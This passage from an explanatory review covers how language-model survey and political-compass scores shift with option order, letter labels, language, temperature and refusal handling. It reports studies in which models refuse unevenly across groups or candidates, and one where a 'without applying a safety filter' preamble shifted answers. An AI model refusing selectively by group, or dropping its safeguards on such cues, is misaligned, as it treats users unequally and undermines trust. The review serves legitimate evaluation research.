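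On surveys, the best evidence that steadier text isn't just repeated refusal comes from Ahnert and colleagues, who had newer open models predict how people with given backgrounds would answer political questions. They compared four versions of each option list, with letters or full text, in the original or reversed order. Their agreement score, Fleiss's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, it was 0.27 with first-token scoring and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. Making the model write out one permitted option, with no explanation, gave 0.74. Both of the steadier methods had to end in a listed option, so refusals can't explain the difference, and the long reply added almost nothing. (The models were predicting other people's answers, which may be steadier or less steady than their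 own.)

### The pull of the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large survey run by the US Census Bureau. The questions asked for facts rather than opinions, such as the person's sex, income, health insurance and whether they had given birth in the past year. The researchers measured the answers the same way Santurkar and colleagues had measured opinions, using the rescaled probabilities of the answer letters.

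They first looked for a preference for the letter A. With k options in random order, a model that ignores the letters should choose "A" with probability 1/k, so they defined

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k.

A model that always picks "A" from four options scores 0.75 on the bias measure. All 43 models had a substantial bias, and many of those with a few billion parameters or fewer almost always chose "A". Tuned chat models were about as biased as base models. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2's answers look like those of a population with far too many women.

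To remove the bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over all the possible orders, or over a large sample of them where there were too many. (A later section follows this kind of averaging on a political questionnaire.) Two invented models show what can be left:

| | "Yes" when it is option A | "Yes" when it is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model Y | 95% | 65% | 80% |

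The order of the options affects both models. After averaging, Y still leans towards "yes", but X no longer leans either way because its two opposite letter preferences cancel to give 50%.

After averaging, the base models split their probability almost evenly between the options on every question, including the one about giving birth, to which most people answer "no". The chat models' answers varied more from question to question but were generally no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

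Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern on the Pew polls in OpinionQA and on international opinion surveys. Every model seemed most similar to the groups whose own answers were closest to an even split. A program has no sex or income, so an even split could be a sensible reply to questions about those, but these surveys asked about opinions.

This offers a mundane explanation for part of what Santurkar and colleagues reported. Their base models seemed closest to people who were lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic, and these groups have the most evenly divided answers within the categories of income, ideology and religion. The models seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and those groups' answers are among the least evenly divided. A model that spread its probability at random would produce the same ranking of groups.

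Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans after feedback training could be an artefact too. This is less certain, since Santurkar and colleagues had found the shift in OpenAI's models, which the later study did not test on the opinion polls because of the cost.

### A letter or a place in the list?

In an ordinary list, the first option is also option A, so a model's preference for it could come from its letter or its position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two by putting "B" before "A" in some prompts. Both effects appeared on most questions. The letter effect was more common, and the position effect shrank more as models grew.

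The researchers suspected that models favour "A" because it is a common first word in English sentences, so they replaced "B" with "I", which is even more common. Small models then preferred "I". With labels closer in frequency, such as R, S and N, letter effects became somewhat rarer but position effects grew. Neutral labels are therefore not enough to remove bias, because a model without a favourite letter may rely more on the order of the options.

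### Whether people do the same

People are sensitive to the order of options too. They tend to favour options near the top in written surveys and those near the end when an interviewer reads the list aloud. One explanation is that many respondents settle for an acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one. Wording also affects their answers, and more people may agree that something should be "not allowed" than that it should be "forbidden". So a model that changes its answer when the list changes might only be doing what a person would do.

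Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested this on nine models, mostly versions of Llama 2, with 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew polls. In 739 pairs, the second version contained a change known to shift people's answers:

- a statement to agree with in place of a neutral question (176 pairs)
- a word like "forbidden" in place of "not allowed" (40)
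- the options in reverse order (271)
- an added "don't know" option (126)
- an added middle option (126).

In the other pairs, the second version had typos or scrambled letters, which people mostly ignore when reading. Tjuatja and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version at a temperature of 1 and checked whether the average shift was statistically significant and went in the same direction as people's answers shift.

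No model matched people on all five changes, and all nine shifted significantly on at least some of the typos and scrambled words. The base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters came closest to the human pattern. Feedback training seemed to make the match with people worse, since the Llama 2 chat models reacted less than their base versions to the changes that affect people's answers and more to the ones that don't. A researcher who wanted a respondent immune to loaded questions might welcome the weaker reactions, but not the stronger ones.

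Nobody put these exact pairs to people, so the comparison relies on the direction of effects in older studies, not their size. The researchers also left out GPT-4 because it rarely gave a valid answer. Braun objects to the questions meant to test for a habit of agreeing. Many began "Wouldn't you agree", a phrase that is itself known to influence people, so they isolate that habit poorly.

Still, an evaluator can't excuse a model's order effects as a human trait when typos in the question also change its answers.

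### Later models and the last option

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) extended this work to nine newer models and 62 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers asked each model every question 25 times in each of 12 versions, for a total of 167,400 interviews. Every model chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold, with the largest in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When the researchers reversed the options, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69% of the questions, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did so on 50%, and the smallest Llama on none.

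The models received the questions as text, but their answers resembled those of people listening to an interviewer. This also seems to contradict the preference for "A", which is normally the first option. However, the experiments differed in several ways. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the probabilities of letters, while Rupprecht and colleagues collected written answers to numbered options. Rupprecht and colleagues also describe their reversed lists inconsistently, leaving it unclear whether each option kept its number, so the preference could be for a position, a number or both. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews this literature and concludes that the size of option bias is well established but its direction is still disputed.

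The effects can be large enough to change a survey result. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) rescaled survey answers to run from 0 to 1 and found that reversing the options moved the average by about 0.20, again favouring later options. On a five-point scale, that is 0.8 of a step, nearly the distance from "neutral" to "agree". People also show order effects, but these are generally modest.

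### Position, word and verdict in current models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the most detailed test of recent commercial models. It covers ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million answers. The test pairs "Do you approve?" with "Do you oppose?", which separates a model's position on the dilemma from its bias, as reversed items do in a personality questionnaire. The bias is the probability that a model endorses an action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, minus the probability that it does so when "no" is. A model that says "no" 90% of the time to both questions has a bias of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, although on average it favours neither side. An evaluator who asked only "Do you approve?" would record strong disapproval.

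Huang then varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, which separates a preference for a word from a preference for a place. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first. A pull towards the word "no" contributed −0.70 and a pull towards the last option −0.21. Shuffling the options would have removed only the smaller part. (Some of this model's answers were unusable, so the exact figures are less certain than most.)

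Other models had a bias that this check would miss. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had a bias of only −0.08 on the yes/no questions. But when Huang labelled the options A and B and balanced both letters and positions, the model leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. A bias towards the word "no" can hide this tendency in a yes/no test.

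Longer reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not reliably remove the others. Sonnet 4.5's bias fell by 0.70, and Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting had only small biases of every kind. But the name of a setting is a poor guide to how much a model reasons. On the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 gave 96.5% of its answers without any reasoning.

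Huang also removed the options and had the models write what they would do in their own words. The models chose one side in 97.5% of their replies. Two judge models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the classifications and never assigned a reply to opposite sides. The resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with ratings that the models had given separately on numerical scales. This agreement between two methods supports written answers more strongly than low entropy does. Written answers may work less well for political questions, because developers train chat models to avoid taking sides on them, while a dilemma only requires a choice between two actions.

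The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model's ratings were near the middle, and they almost vanished where the ratings clearly favoured one side. Tjuatja and colleagues had found that older models' answers were no more likely to shift on questions where the models were uncertain. But the study measured uncertainty from the multiple-choice answers themselves, and a strong preference for one letter can make an undecided model look certain. If Huang's pattern holds for political items, the order of the options will matter most for propositions where a model doesn't clearly favour either side.

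## What a score leaves out when refusals are dropped

Huang's models picked a side in nearly every reply about a moral dilemma, but chat models often decline to do so on political questions. Many evaluators leave these refusals out when they calculate a score. This doesn't distort the score if the model would have answered the questions it refused much as it answered the rest. But models tend to refuse because of something in the question, such as its topic or the people it names, and the same thing may affect what they would have answered.

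### What 22 missing answers can hide

Suppose a model receives 62 propositions, gives valid answers to 40 and agrees with 30 of those. An evaluator who drops the other 22 reports 30/40, or 75% agreement. If the model would have disagreed with all 22, the rate over the whole test would be 30/62, or 48%. If it would have agreed with all of them, the rate would be 52/62, or 84%. In general, with N items, V valid answers and A agreements,

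A/N ≤ rate over all items ≤ (A + N − V)/N.

The gap between the two bounds is (N − V)/N, the share of missing answers. Here it is 35 percentage points. The lower bound is under half, so the 40 answers don't establish that the model agrees with most of the items on the test.

| Treatment of the 22 refusals | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% agree | The model would agree with the refused items as often as with the others |
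| Count each as half an agreement (midpoint imputation) | 66% agree | A refusal is a position halfway between the two sides |
| Report them as a category | 48% agree, 16% disagree, 35% refuse | None about the missing answers |

Midpoint imputation, which scores each refusal at the middle of the scale, gives this model the same score as one that answered all 62 items and agreed with 41. On a political scale, it moves the score of any model that refuses a lot towards the centre.

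*GYROval* drops refusals and unreadable replies, then repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most common answer to that item, as part of a set of 48 versions of the analysis. A conclusion that holds in all 48 is safer than one based on a single version, but this check is less strict than the bounds because it still assumes that the missing answers resemble the ones the model gave.

Dropping refusals also changes what the test covers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to the European Social Survey and excluded any question that at least one model always refused. One excluded question asked respondents to place themselves on the left-right scale, which is about as direct as a political question can be. People also skipped this question more than any other, at 14.9%, although the median person answered all 47 questions.

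Refusals can be concentrated on one topic even when a model seldom refuses overall. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), where prompts included a persona's biography, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time on average, but 72% on abortion and 2.5% on Ukraine. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of the time overall, but 17% on abortion. We would learn little about Haiku's views on abortion from an average over the remaining answers. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa, where instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones.

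Some tests get so few refusals that dropping them has little effect on the score. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives refusal rates for requests to argue one side of an issue. Among models from five leading companies, the rates range from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3. A model that the researchers trained to treat both sides alike refused 0% of the requests. With 1% of answers missing, the upper and lower bounds on the score are one point apart.

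### Telling refusals from other replies

Replies can depart from a plain answer in at least five ways:

- *Full refusal*: the model declines and stops, as in "I can't assist with that request."
- *Partial refusal*: the model does some of what the prompt asked but declines the rest or adds ethical objections.
- *Disclaimer followed by an answer*: the model writes that it is an AI without opinions, then picks an option anyway.
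- *Rejected premise*: the model disputes the question, for example by replying that an event in it never happened.
- *Unreadable output*: the reply may contain an answer, but the scoring program can't extract it.

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a biosecurity paper, tested a list of 31 phrases against human labels for 200 replies. Of the replies the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in less direct language. Phrase searches can also mistake answers for refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a medical question that began "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and went on to give advice. The list of 31 phrases contains "As an AI", so on an opinion test it would exclude clear answers that begin with that disclaimer.

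A second model usually identifies refusals better than a phrase list does. On the same 200 replies, GPT-4o matched the human labels 94% of the time and the phrase list 77.5%. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since the three annotators in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) agreed with one another on only 90 to 95% of replies.

Partial refusals are hard to tell apart from compliance. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) used a phrase search to catch obvious refusals, then had a model sort the remaining replies into refusal, partial refusal and compliance. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 98.4% for refusals, 55.9% for partial refusals and 53.5% for compliance. The model often mistook compliant replies for partial refusals.

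### "Refusal Is Not Scored"

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined what a bias test loses when it discards refusals. They gave three small models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) prompts about an American or a North Korean with a present or past mental health condition. Half of the prompts asked how the model would feel about, say, renting this person a room, and wanted a rating and an explanation. The other half asked what someone should do, for instance about housing assistance. Each half produced 360 replies. Gemma and Mistral never refused, but Llama did:

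| Llama's refusals | North Korean | American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How would you feel?" | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| "What should be done?" | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

A standard test would have removed all 154 refusals before scoring. In the first half, that would leave 17 of Llama's replies about North Koreans and 40 about Americans. The bounds on any percentage calculated from these replies would be 72 points apart for North Koreans and 33 for Americans.

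Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and ran seven bias detectors over all the replies: two dictionaries of loaded or hurtful words, a toxicity classifier, and four language models acting as judges. The gap between the nationalities shrank for most of the detectors that could tell the two groups apart. On the first half, one dictionary had scored the replies about North Koreans as 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans, and with the refusals included the ratio was 1.95. The Mistral judge's ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78. A polite refusal contains no offensive words, so it counts as a clean reply, and the group that Llama refused more often had more clean replies. The other dictionary's ratio rose, but only because the program split "can't" into "can" and "t", and that dictionary lists "can" as a hurtful word.

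Even a better judge would miss a difference in refusal rates, because each detector reads one reply at a time and the difference only exists across replies. The Llama judge did describe 10 of the 154 refusals as unequal service in themselves, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans because it had no information about which group got more of them.

The refusal count was also easy to get wrong. Llama wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe in twenty refusals about North Koreans, and a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed them all. Without those twenty, the ratio in the second half would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

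Counting disclaimers as refusals could also have hidden the gap in refusals between the two groups. Across the three models, 28 replies about Americans in the first half opened with an "as an AI" disclaimer before answering, compared with 8 about North Koreans. Adding these to the refusals gives nearly equal totals of 48 for Americans and 51 for North Koreans, out of 180 each. Kashif and colleagues recommend recording disclaimers followed by an answer as a separate category, and reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias found in the answers.

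Their experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Every refusal came from one model, Llama. All three models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers ran them in a compressed (quantised) form, so the results are not evidence about leading systems. They also chose prompts meant to expose bias, so the refusal rates of 33 to 97% are a poor guide to ordinary use. North Korea is an awkward test case too, since Llama may have been reacting to sanctions rather than to nationality. These are good reasons not to generalise about Llama, but they do not affect the point about scoring, which only requires that a model refuses unevenly and that the evaluator discards the refusals.

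### When a model refuses one of two mirrored prompts

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) designed their test to compare a model's replies to paired scenarios. They wrote 61 scenarios of war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the countries. In one version, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians, and in the other, Ukrainian forces do the same to Russians. Seven open models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue for one side. The table covers 600 pairs per model, all involving countries in conflict or tension. "One-sided" means the model showed the behavior in only one of the two versions.

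| Model | Full refusals (% of replies) | Partial refusals (% of replies) | One-sided full refusals (% of pairs) | One-sided rejected premises (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 122B | 22.2 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, 397B | 10.6 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 14.2 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
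| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The top two models have nearly the same rate of full refusals but differ considerably in how consistently they refuse. GPT-OSS 120B fully refused both versions in about 83% of the pairs where it fully refused at least one, compared with about 42% for Qwen 122B. Some of Qwen's other replies in those pairs may have been partial refusals.

Claude Opus 4.5 judged how unequally each model treated the two countries, on a scale from 0 to 15. Qwen 122B had the worst average of the seven models, 4.96, but its average fell to 3.56 when pairs containing a refusal were dropped. GPT-OSS 120B had the best average, 2.87, which rose to 2.98. Leaving out refusals would move Qwen from last place to third. Abboud and colleagues warn against ranking models this way, because it leaves each model with a different set of pairs.

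Some of the unequal treatment came from what the models found plausible, not from a preference for one country. A model that knows how two countries really stand may find one version of a story believable and "correct" the other. When the researchers told the models to assume the stated facts were accurate, one-sided rejections became rarer and the scores of both Qwen models and MiniMax improved. Whatever the cause, the user gets a legal analysis in one case and a correction in the other.

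### Refusals that depend on who is named

The same thing happened with candidates in the 2024 US election. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, used models' near-daily predictions of the share of voters who would view a candidate favourably. Claude 3 Haiku gave percentages for Donald Trump but refused for Kamala Harris, on the grounds that it avoided "partisan predictions". The researchers excluded models that refused or gave unusable answers, so their figures for the two candidates come from different sets of models. All nine models that remained for Harris overestimated her popularity. The researchers note that models that give a confident number may not be typical of the rest.

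In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) had models answer a questionnaire about abortion stigma as 627 invented American women, three times per persona. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused outright, and it was also the only model that refused in the study by Kashif and colleagues. The table gives the share of personas for which it refused at least once.

| Persona | Refused | Comparison group | Refused |
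|---|---|---|---|
| Race "Other" | 75.0% | White | 8.1% |
| Did not finish high school | 61.2% | Some college | 4.2% |
| Aged 15 to 18 | 60.0% | Aged 19 to 24 | 6.6% |
| Very religious | 42.6% | Somewhat religious | 7.8% |

The reason given in some of these refusals was that a minor was involved, which helps to explain the figure for teenagers. In others, it was that the questionnaire's options stigmatised women who had had abortions. Llama refused 9% of all attempts, 17% of personas at least once, and 3% of personas all three times. Sharma and colleagues dropped the personas refused all three times and averaged the valid answers for the rest, so the personas Llama refused most often have the least data. They report the refusals separately.

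Khorramrouz and Levy studied requests that models should refuse. They asked three models to write demeaning content about 41 groups, using the same 800 templates for each group. The models refused most often for Mexicans among the nationalities, transgender people among the genders and Jews among the religions, and least often for groups such as Americans, men and Taoists. The exception was GPT-4o, whose refusal rates did not differ significantly by gender. An evaluator who saw only the texts the models wrote would find more of them attacking Americans than Mexicans, and could mistake better protection of Mexicans for hostility to Americans.

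### A failed measurement or a position?

Dropping a refusal treats it as a failed measurement. The inconsistency of refusals is decent evidence for this view, but ordinary answers also change with language and layout, and evaluators don't discard those. A model with a settled policy of not giving opinions on abortion should refuse every time, yet of the 107 personas for which Llama refused at least once, it also answered at least once for 90. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, probably because particular English words triggered the refusals. Barmettler also found that refusal rates depended on language.

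The opposing view is that declining to take sides is itself a position. The best support for it comes from Timoneda (2026), *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, which tested six systems on five topics, including whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six agreed with the user about pizza, even those that mostly refused to take a position on abortion. Those systems could give an opinion, so their refusal on abortion looks like a policy. Timoneda records whether a system takes a position separately from which position it takes and, like Narayanan and Kapoor, counts a balanced answer that takes no position as a refusal.

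If refusing is a position, the 22 missing answers in the example don't conceal an "agree" or "disagree", and 48% is the model's rate of agreement. Whether that position is neutral is a separate question. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) calls refusal a potentially valid form of neutrality, while *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that inaction can also favour a side, since staying neutral in an international conflict often helps the stronger country. Neither view justifies scoring refusals at the midpoint of the scale, because declining to discuss taxes is not the same as favouring a medium level of tax.

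The second view fits some refusals much better than others. When GPT-OSS 120B refused one version of a scenario, it usually refused the other too, which is consistent with staying out of the dispute. Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but answered for Trump, which can't be called declining to take sides. An evaluator can tell these kinds of refusal apart by repeating the item and reversing it. If a model refuses both "The rich are too highly taxed" and "The rich are not taxed enough" ten times out of ten, "declines to answer" fairly describes its stated position. If it refuses only one of them, it may be favoring one side or reacting to a word, and the evaluator needs to test more rewordings to find out which.

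Reporting refusals as their own category lets readers calculate the bounds if they treat refusals as failed measurements, or see how often the model refused if they count refusing as a position. They can't do either from a score of 75% alone.

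## One questionnaire given in 300 different ways

Most of the experiments so far changed one or two features of a prompt and kept the rest fixed. In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues varied six at once on the Political Compass Test (PCT), to estimate both a model's average position and how much each feature moves it. They tested eight open models: Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. The six features were:

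- the language (14 of them)
- an introduction before the question (none, or one of five, such as the test's own preamble or a request to answer quickly)
- the wording of the instruction to answer (5)
- whether the question or the list of options came first (2)
- the option labels (capital letters, small letters, or numbers starting from 1 or from 0)
- the arrangement of labels and options (4).

In some runs, the researchers also gave the model a political persona, such as a libertarian left-winger, using one of ten descriptions. They ran every model at three levels of numerical precision, because people often compress open models to run them on smaller machines.

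### Covering the possibilities with a small sample

Each proposition can be presented in 14 × 6 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 13,440 ways without a persona, and in ten times as many with a persona. Trying them all on 62 propositions, with no persona and with each of five personas, at three levels of precision, would take about 127 million answers per model. The researchers' runs used about 40 hours of GPU time. At the same speed, the full set would have taken about 15,000 hours.

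They used *Latin Hypercube Sampling* instead, which draws a small sample that still covers every setting of every feature evenly. Suppose an evaluator can afford four prompts and wants to vary four label formats and four arrangements. A random draw from the 16 combinations could easily miss one of the arrangements. Latin Hypercube Sampling picks exactly one combination from each row and each column, like four rooks on a chessboard that can't attack one another:

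| Labels | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 | Arrangement 3 | Arrangement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | × | | | |
| a, b, c, d | | | × | |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | | | | × |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | | × | | |

A third feature with four settings would add a dimension to the table, but four prompts could still include every setting. Debevc and colleagues drew 300 configurations for each combination of model, precision and persona, so each language appears about 21 times, each instruction about 60 times and each label format about 75 times.

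Because the design uses only 300 configurations, each pairing of a language with an instruction appears about four times. That is too few to tell whether a particular instruction has an unusual effect in Turkish, though the design can still estimate how much Turkish changes a score on average.

### Rebuilding the website's scoring

To work out the PCT's unpublished weights, the researchers submitted 372 random answer sheets to the website, fitted a linear formula to 322 of the results and used it to predict the other 50. The predictions were off by about 0.003 points on a 20-point scale. In this formula, 18 propositions count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social one. One counts towards neither: whether a free market requires restrictions on multinationals that create monopolies. (A slightly different reconstruction, with 17 economic and 45 social items, appears in Gurgurov,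 Trinley and colleagues (2025), *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*.)

Both axes span 20 points, but the economic axis has 18 items and the social axis has 43, so the average economic item counts for more. Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by an average of 1.11 points (20/18) per economic item, and the social score by an average of 0.47 points (20/43) per social item. This makes the economic score noisier. Random answers produce scores with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, so a single run that puts a model at −2 on the economic axis is weak evidence of a left-wing lean.

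Debevc and colleagues reduced this noise by not sampling answers at all. They used first-token scoring, rescaled the probabilities of the four labels to 100%, and calculated the expected score:

C = (1/|S|) Σₛ Σ_q f_q(p_{q,s}).

Here S is the set of sampled configurations, p_{q,s} gives the model's probabilities for the four answers to proposition q under configuration s, and f_q multiplies each answer's weight by its probability and adds the results. If an answer worth +0.5 has a probability of 80% and one worth −0.5 has 20%, the proposition contributes +0.3.

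### The politics of always choosing the first option

A model that ignores the propositions and always picks the first option still gets a political score. Debevc and colleagues report that it scores about 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half of the chart. Agreement moves the economic score one way on nine items and the other way on the remaining nine, so the effects of a constant answer cancel out. The social items split 31 to 12, which leaves 19 uncancelled. An extreme answer to an average social item is worth about 0.235 points (half of 0.47), and 19 × 0.235 is about 4.5, close to the reported 4.36.

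The sign looks wrong, however. The researchers list "strongly disagree" as the first option, but in Törnberg and Schimmel's coding, agreeing is the conservative answer to most of the social propositions. The experiment's results also suggest that the sign is wrong. One introduction told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote a reply before choosing, this introduction made them more willing to agree, even that astrology explains many things accurately, and moved their social scores 0.6 to 3.1 points in the authoritarian direction. So a model that always strongly agrees probably scores +4.36, and one that always strongly disagrees probably scores −4.36. An evaluator who lists "strongly disagree" first could then mistake a model's habit of picking the first option for the libertarian lean that most studies report.

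The four arrangements of labels and options remove the artefact:

| Arrangement | First option in the list | Option labelled "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Options reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Labels reversed | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the first option strongly disagrees in two arrangements and strongly agrees in the other two. Its social scores are −4.36 twice and +4.36 twice, which average to zero. The same is true of a model that always picks "A". The first two arrangements alone would cancel both biases, but all four are needed to distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a letter.

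Averaging over the four arrangements doesn't remove a tendency to agree, because a model that picks "strongly agree" wherever it appears will score about +4.36 in all of them.

### Splitting the variation in two

A model's score can vary because the model is unsure of its answers or because the prompt has changed. The law of total variance separates the two:

Var[C] = Eₛ[Var(C | s)] + Varₛ(E[C | s]).

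The first term is the model's own uncertainty. It is how much the score would vary if the model drew its answers from its probabilities on a single fixed prompt, averaged over all the prompts. The second term is prompt sensitivity, which is how much the expected score varies from prompt to prompt.

Take a test with one proposition, where agreeing scores +1 and disagreeing scores −1, and two prompts. At a temperature of 1, the model agrees 60% of the time under the first prompt and 40% under the second. Its expected scores are +0.2 and −0.2, so the variance between prompts is 0.2² = 0.04. Under either prompt, the variance of a single answer is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Lowering the temperature changes the two parts but not their sum:

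| Temperature | Agrees under prompt 1 | Agrees under prompt 2 | Model's own uncertainty | Prompt sensitivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At temperature zero, the answer to the first prompt looks perfectly firm, but the second prompt reverses it.

Debevc and colleagues found that total variation in the four largest models stayed roughly flat as they varied the temperature between 0 and 2. At lower temperatures, more of that variation came from differences between prompts and less from the models' own uncertainty. This shift was much larger in Qwen than in Gemma, which seems to have already concentrated its probability on one answer. Someone testing at temperature zero should therefore try more prompts instead of repeating one.

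The researchers recommend a temperature of 1, partly because they think it gives the strongest political signal, which they measure by how far apart the personas' scores are. But in their results, this signal falls steadily as the temperature rises, so it must be strongest at zero. The better reason to use a temperature of 1 is that it doesn't inflate prompt sensitivity.

### What moved the scores, and by how much

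Language was one of the most influential features, especially on the economic axis. Its effect, measured as a standard deviation, was often about 0.5 to 0.8 compass points. The instruction, the label format and the arrangement of options also mattered, and numerical precision mattered least. Introductions that reminded a model it was taking a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre.

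Nearly all these effects were statistically significant in the seven models above 1 billion parameters, but with 5,400 configurations per model, even a trivial effect would be. The effects were modest in size. A shift of 0.8 points is smaller than the shift from changing a single economic answer from one extreme to the other. A shift that small can still change the ranking of models with similar scores. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) found that switching from English to Spanish or French reversed four or five of the ten pairwise rankings among five models.

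Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian, which have less training text, moved the scores by amounts similar to French and German. The personas also stayed in roughly the same regions of the chart in every language. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models apply one broadly shared set of political associations, which translation and wording shift a little, and don't reason differently for each culture. This is plausible, but the prompts never mentioned a country, so the experiment can't show how much a model would adapt to a user in Ljubljana or Tehran.

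### Noise that looks like moderation

Without a persona, the larger models scored as left-libertarian on average, while the smallest Gemma stayed near the centre. To test whether the smallest Gemma was a moderate, the researchers looked at individual propositions. *Directional agreement* is the share of propositions on which a model's most likely answer points in a chosen direction, here left on the economy and libertarian on social questions. Every weighted proposition has two possible answers on each side, so answering at random gives an expected score of 0.50.

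Disagreeing is the libertarian answer to 31 of the 43 social items, so a model that always disagreed would give the libertarian answer 72% of the time, regardless of their content. To correct for this, the researchers calculate the libertarian share separately for those 31 items and the other 12, then average the two. A model that always disagrees then gets 100% in one group and 0% in the other, for an average of 50%.

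| Model | Economic directional agreement | Social directional agreement | Share of economic answers that were "strongly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 79% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.56 | 0.57 | 61% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 52% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.71 | 0.70 | 61% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 0.55 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.60 | 56% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.64 | 74% |
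| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 0.67 | 0.69 | 67% |

The smallest Gemma chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79% of the economic items, but its extreme answers pointed left and right equally often, so its overall score was near the centre. It stayed near the centre when given a persona. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma moved from −2.73 on the economic axis to −7.42 with a Marxist persona and +6.94 with a laissez-faire one.

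When the researchers told the largest Gemma to answer as a centrist, its answers on the economy actually became more moderate. Its share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, but its directional agreement fell only from 0.71 to 0.64, so it still mostly leaned left.

A habit of disagreeing can't raise the corrected directional agreement to 0.70, so the larger models' lean must depend at least partly on what the propositions are about.

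An average directional agreement of 0.71 corresponds to about 13 left-wing answers out of 18. The same 13 items could get left-wing answers under every prompt, or each item could get one under about 71% of prompts, so the average can't support a claim about any single item.

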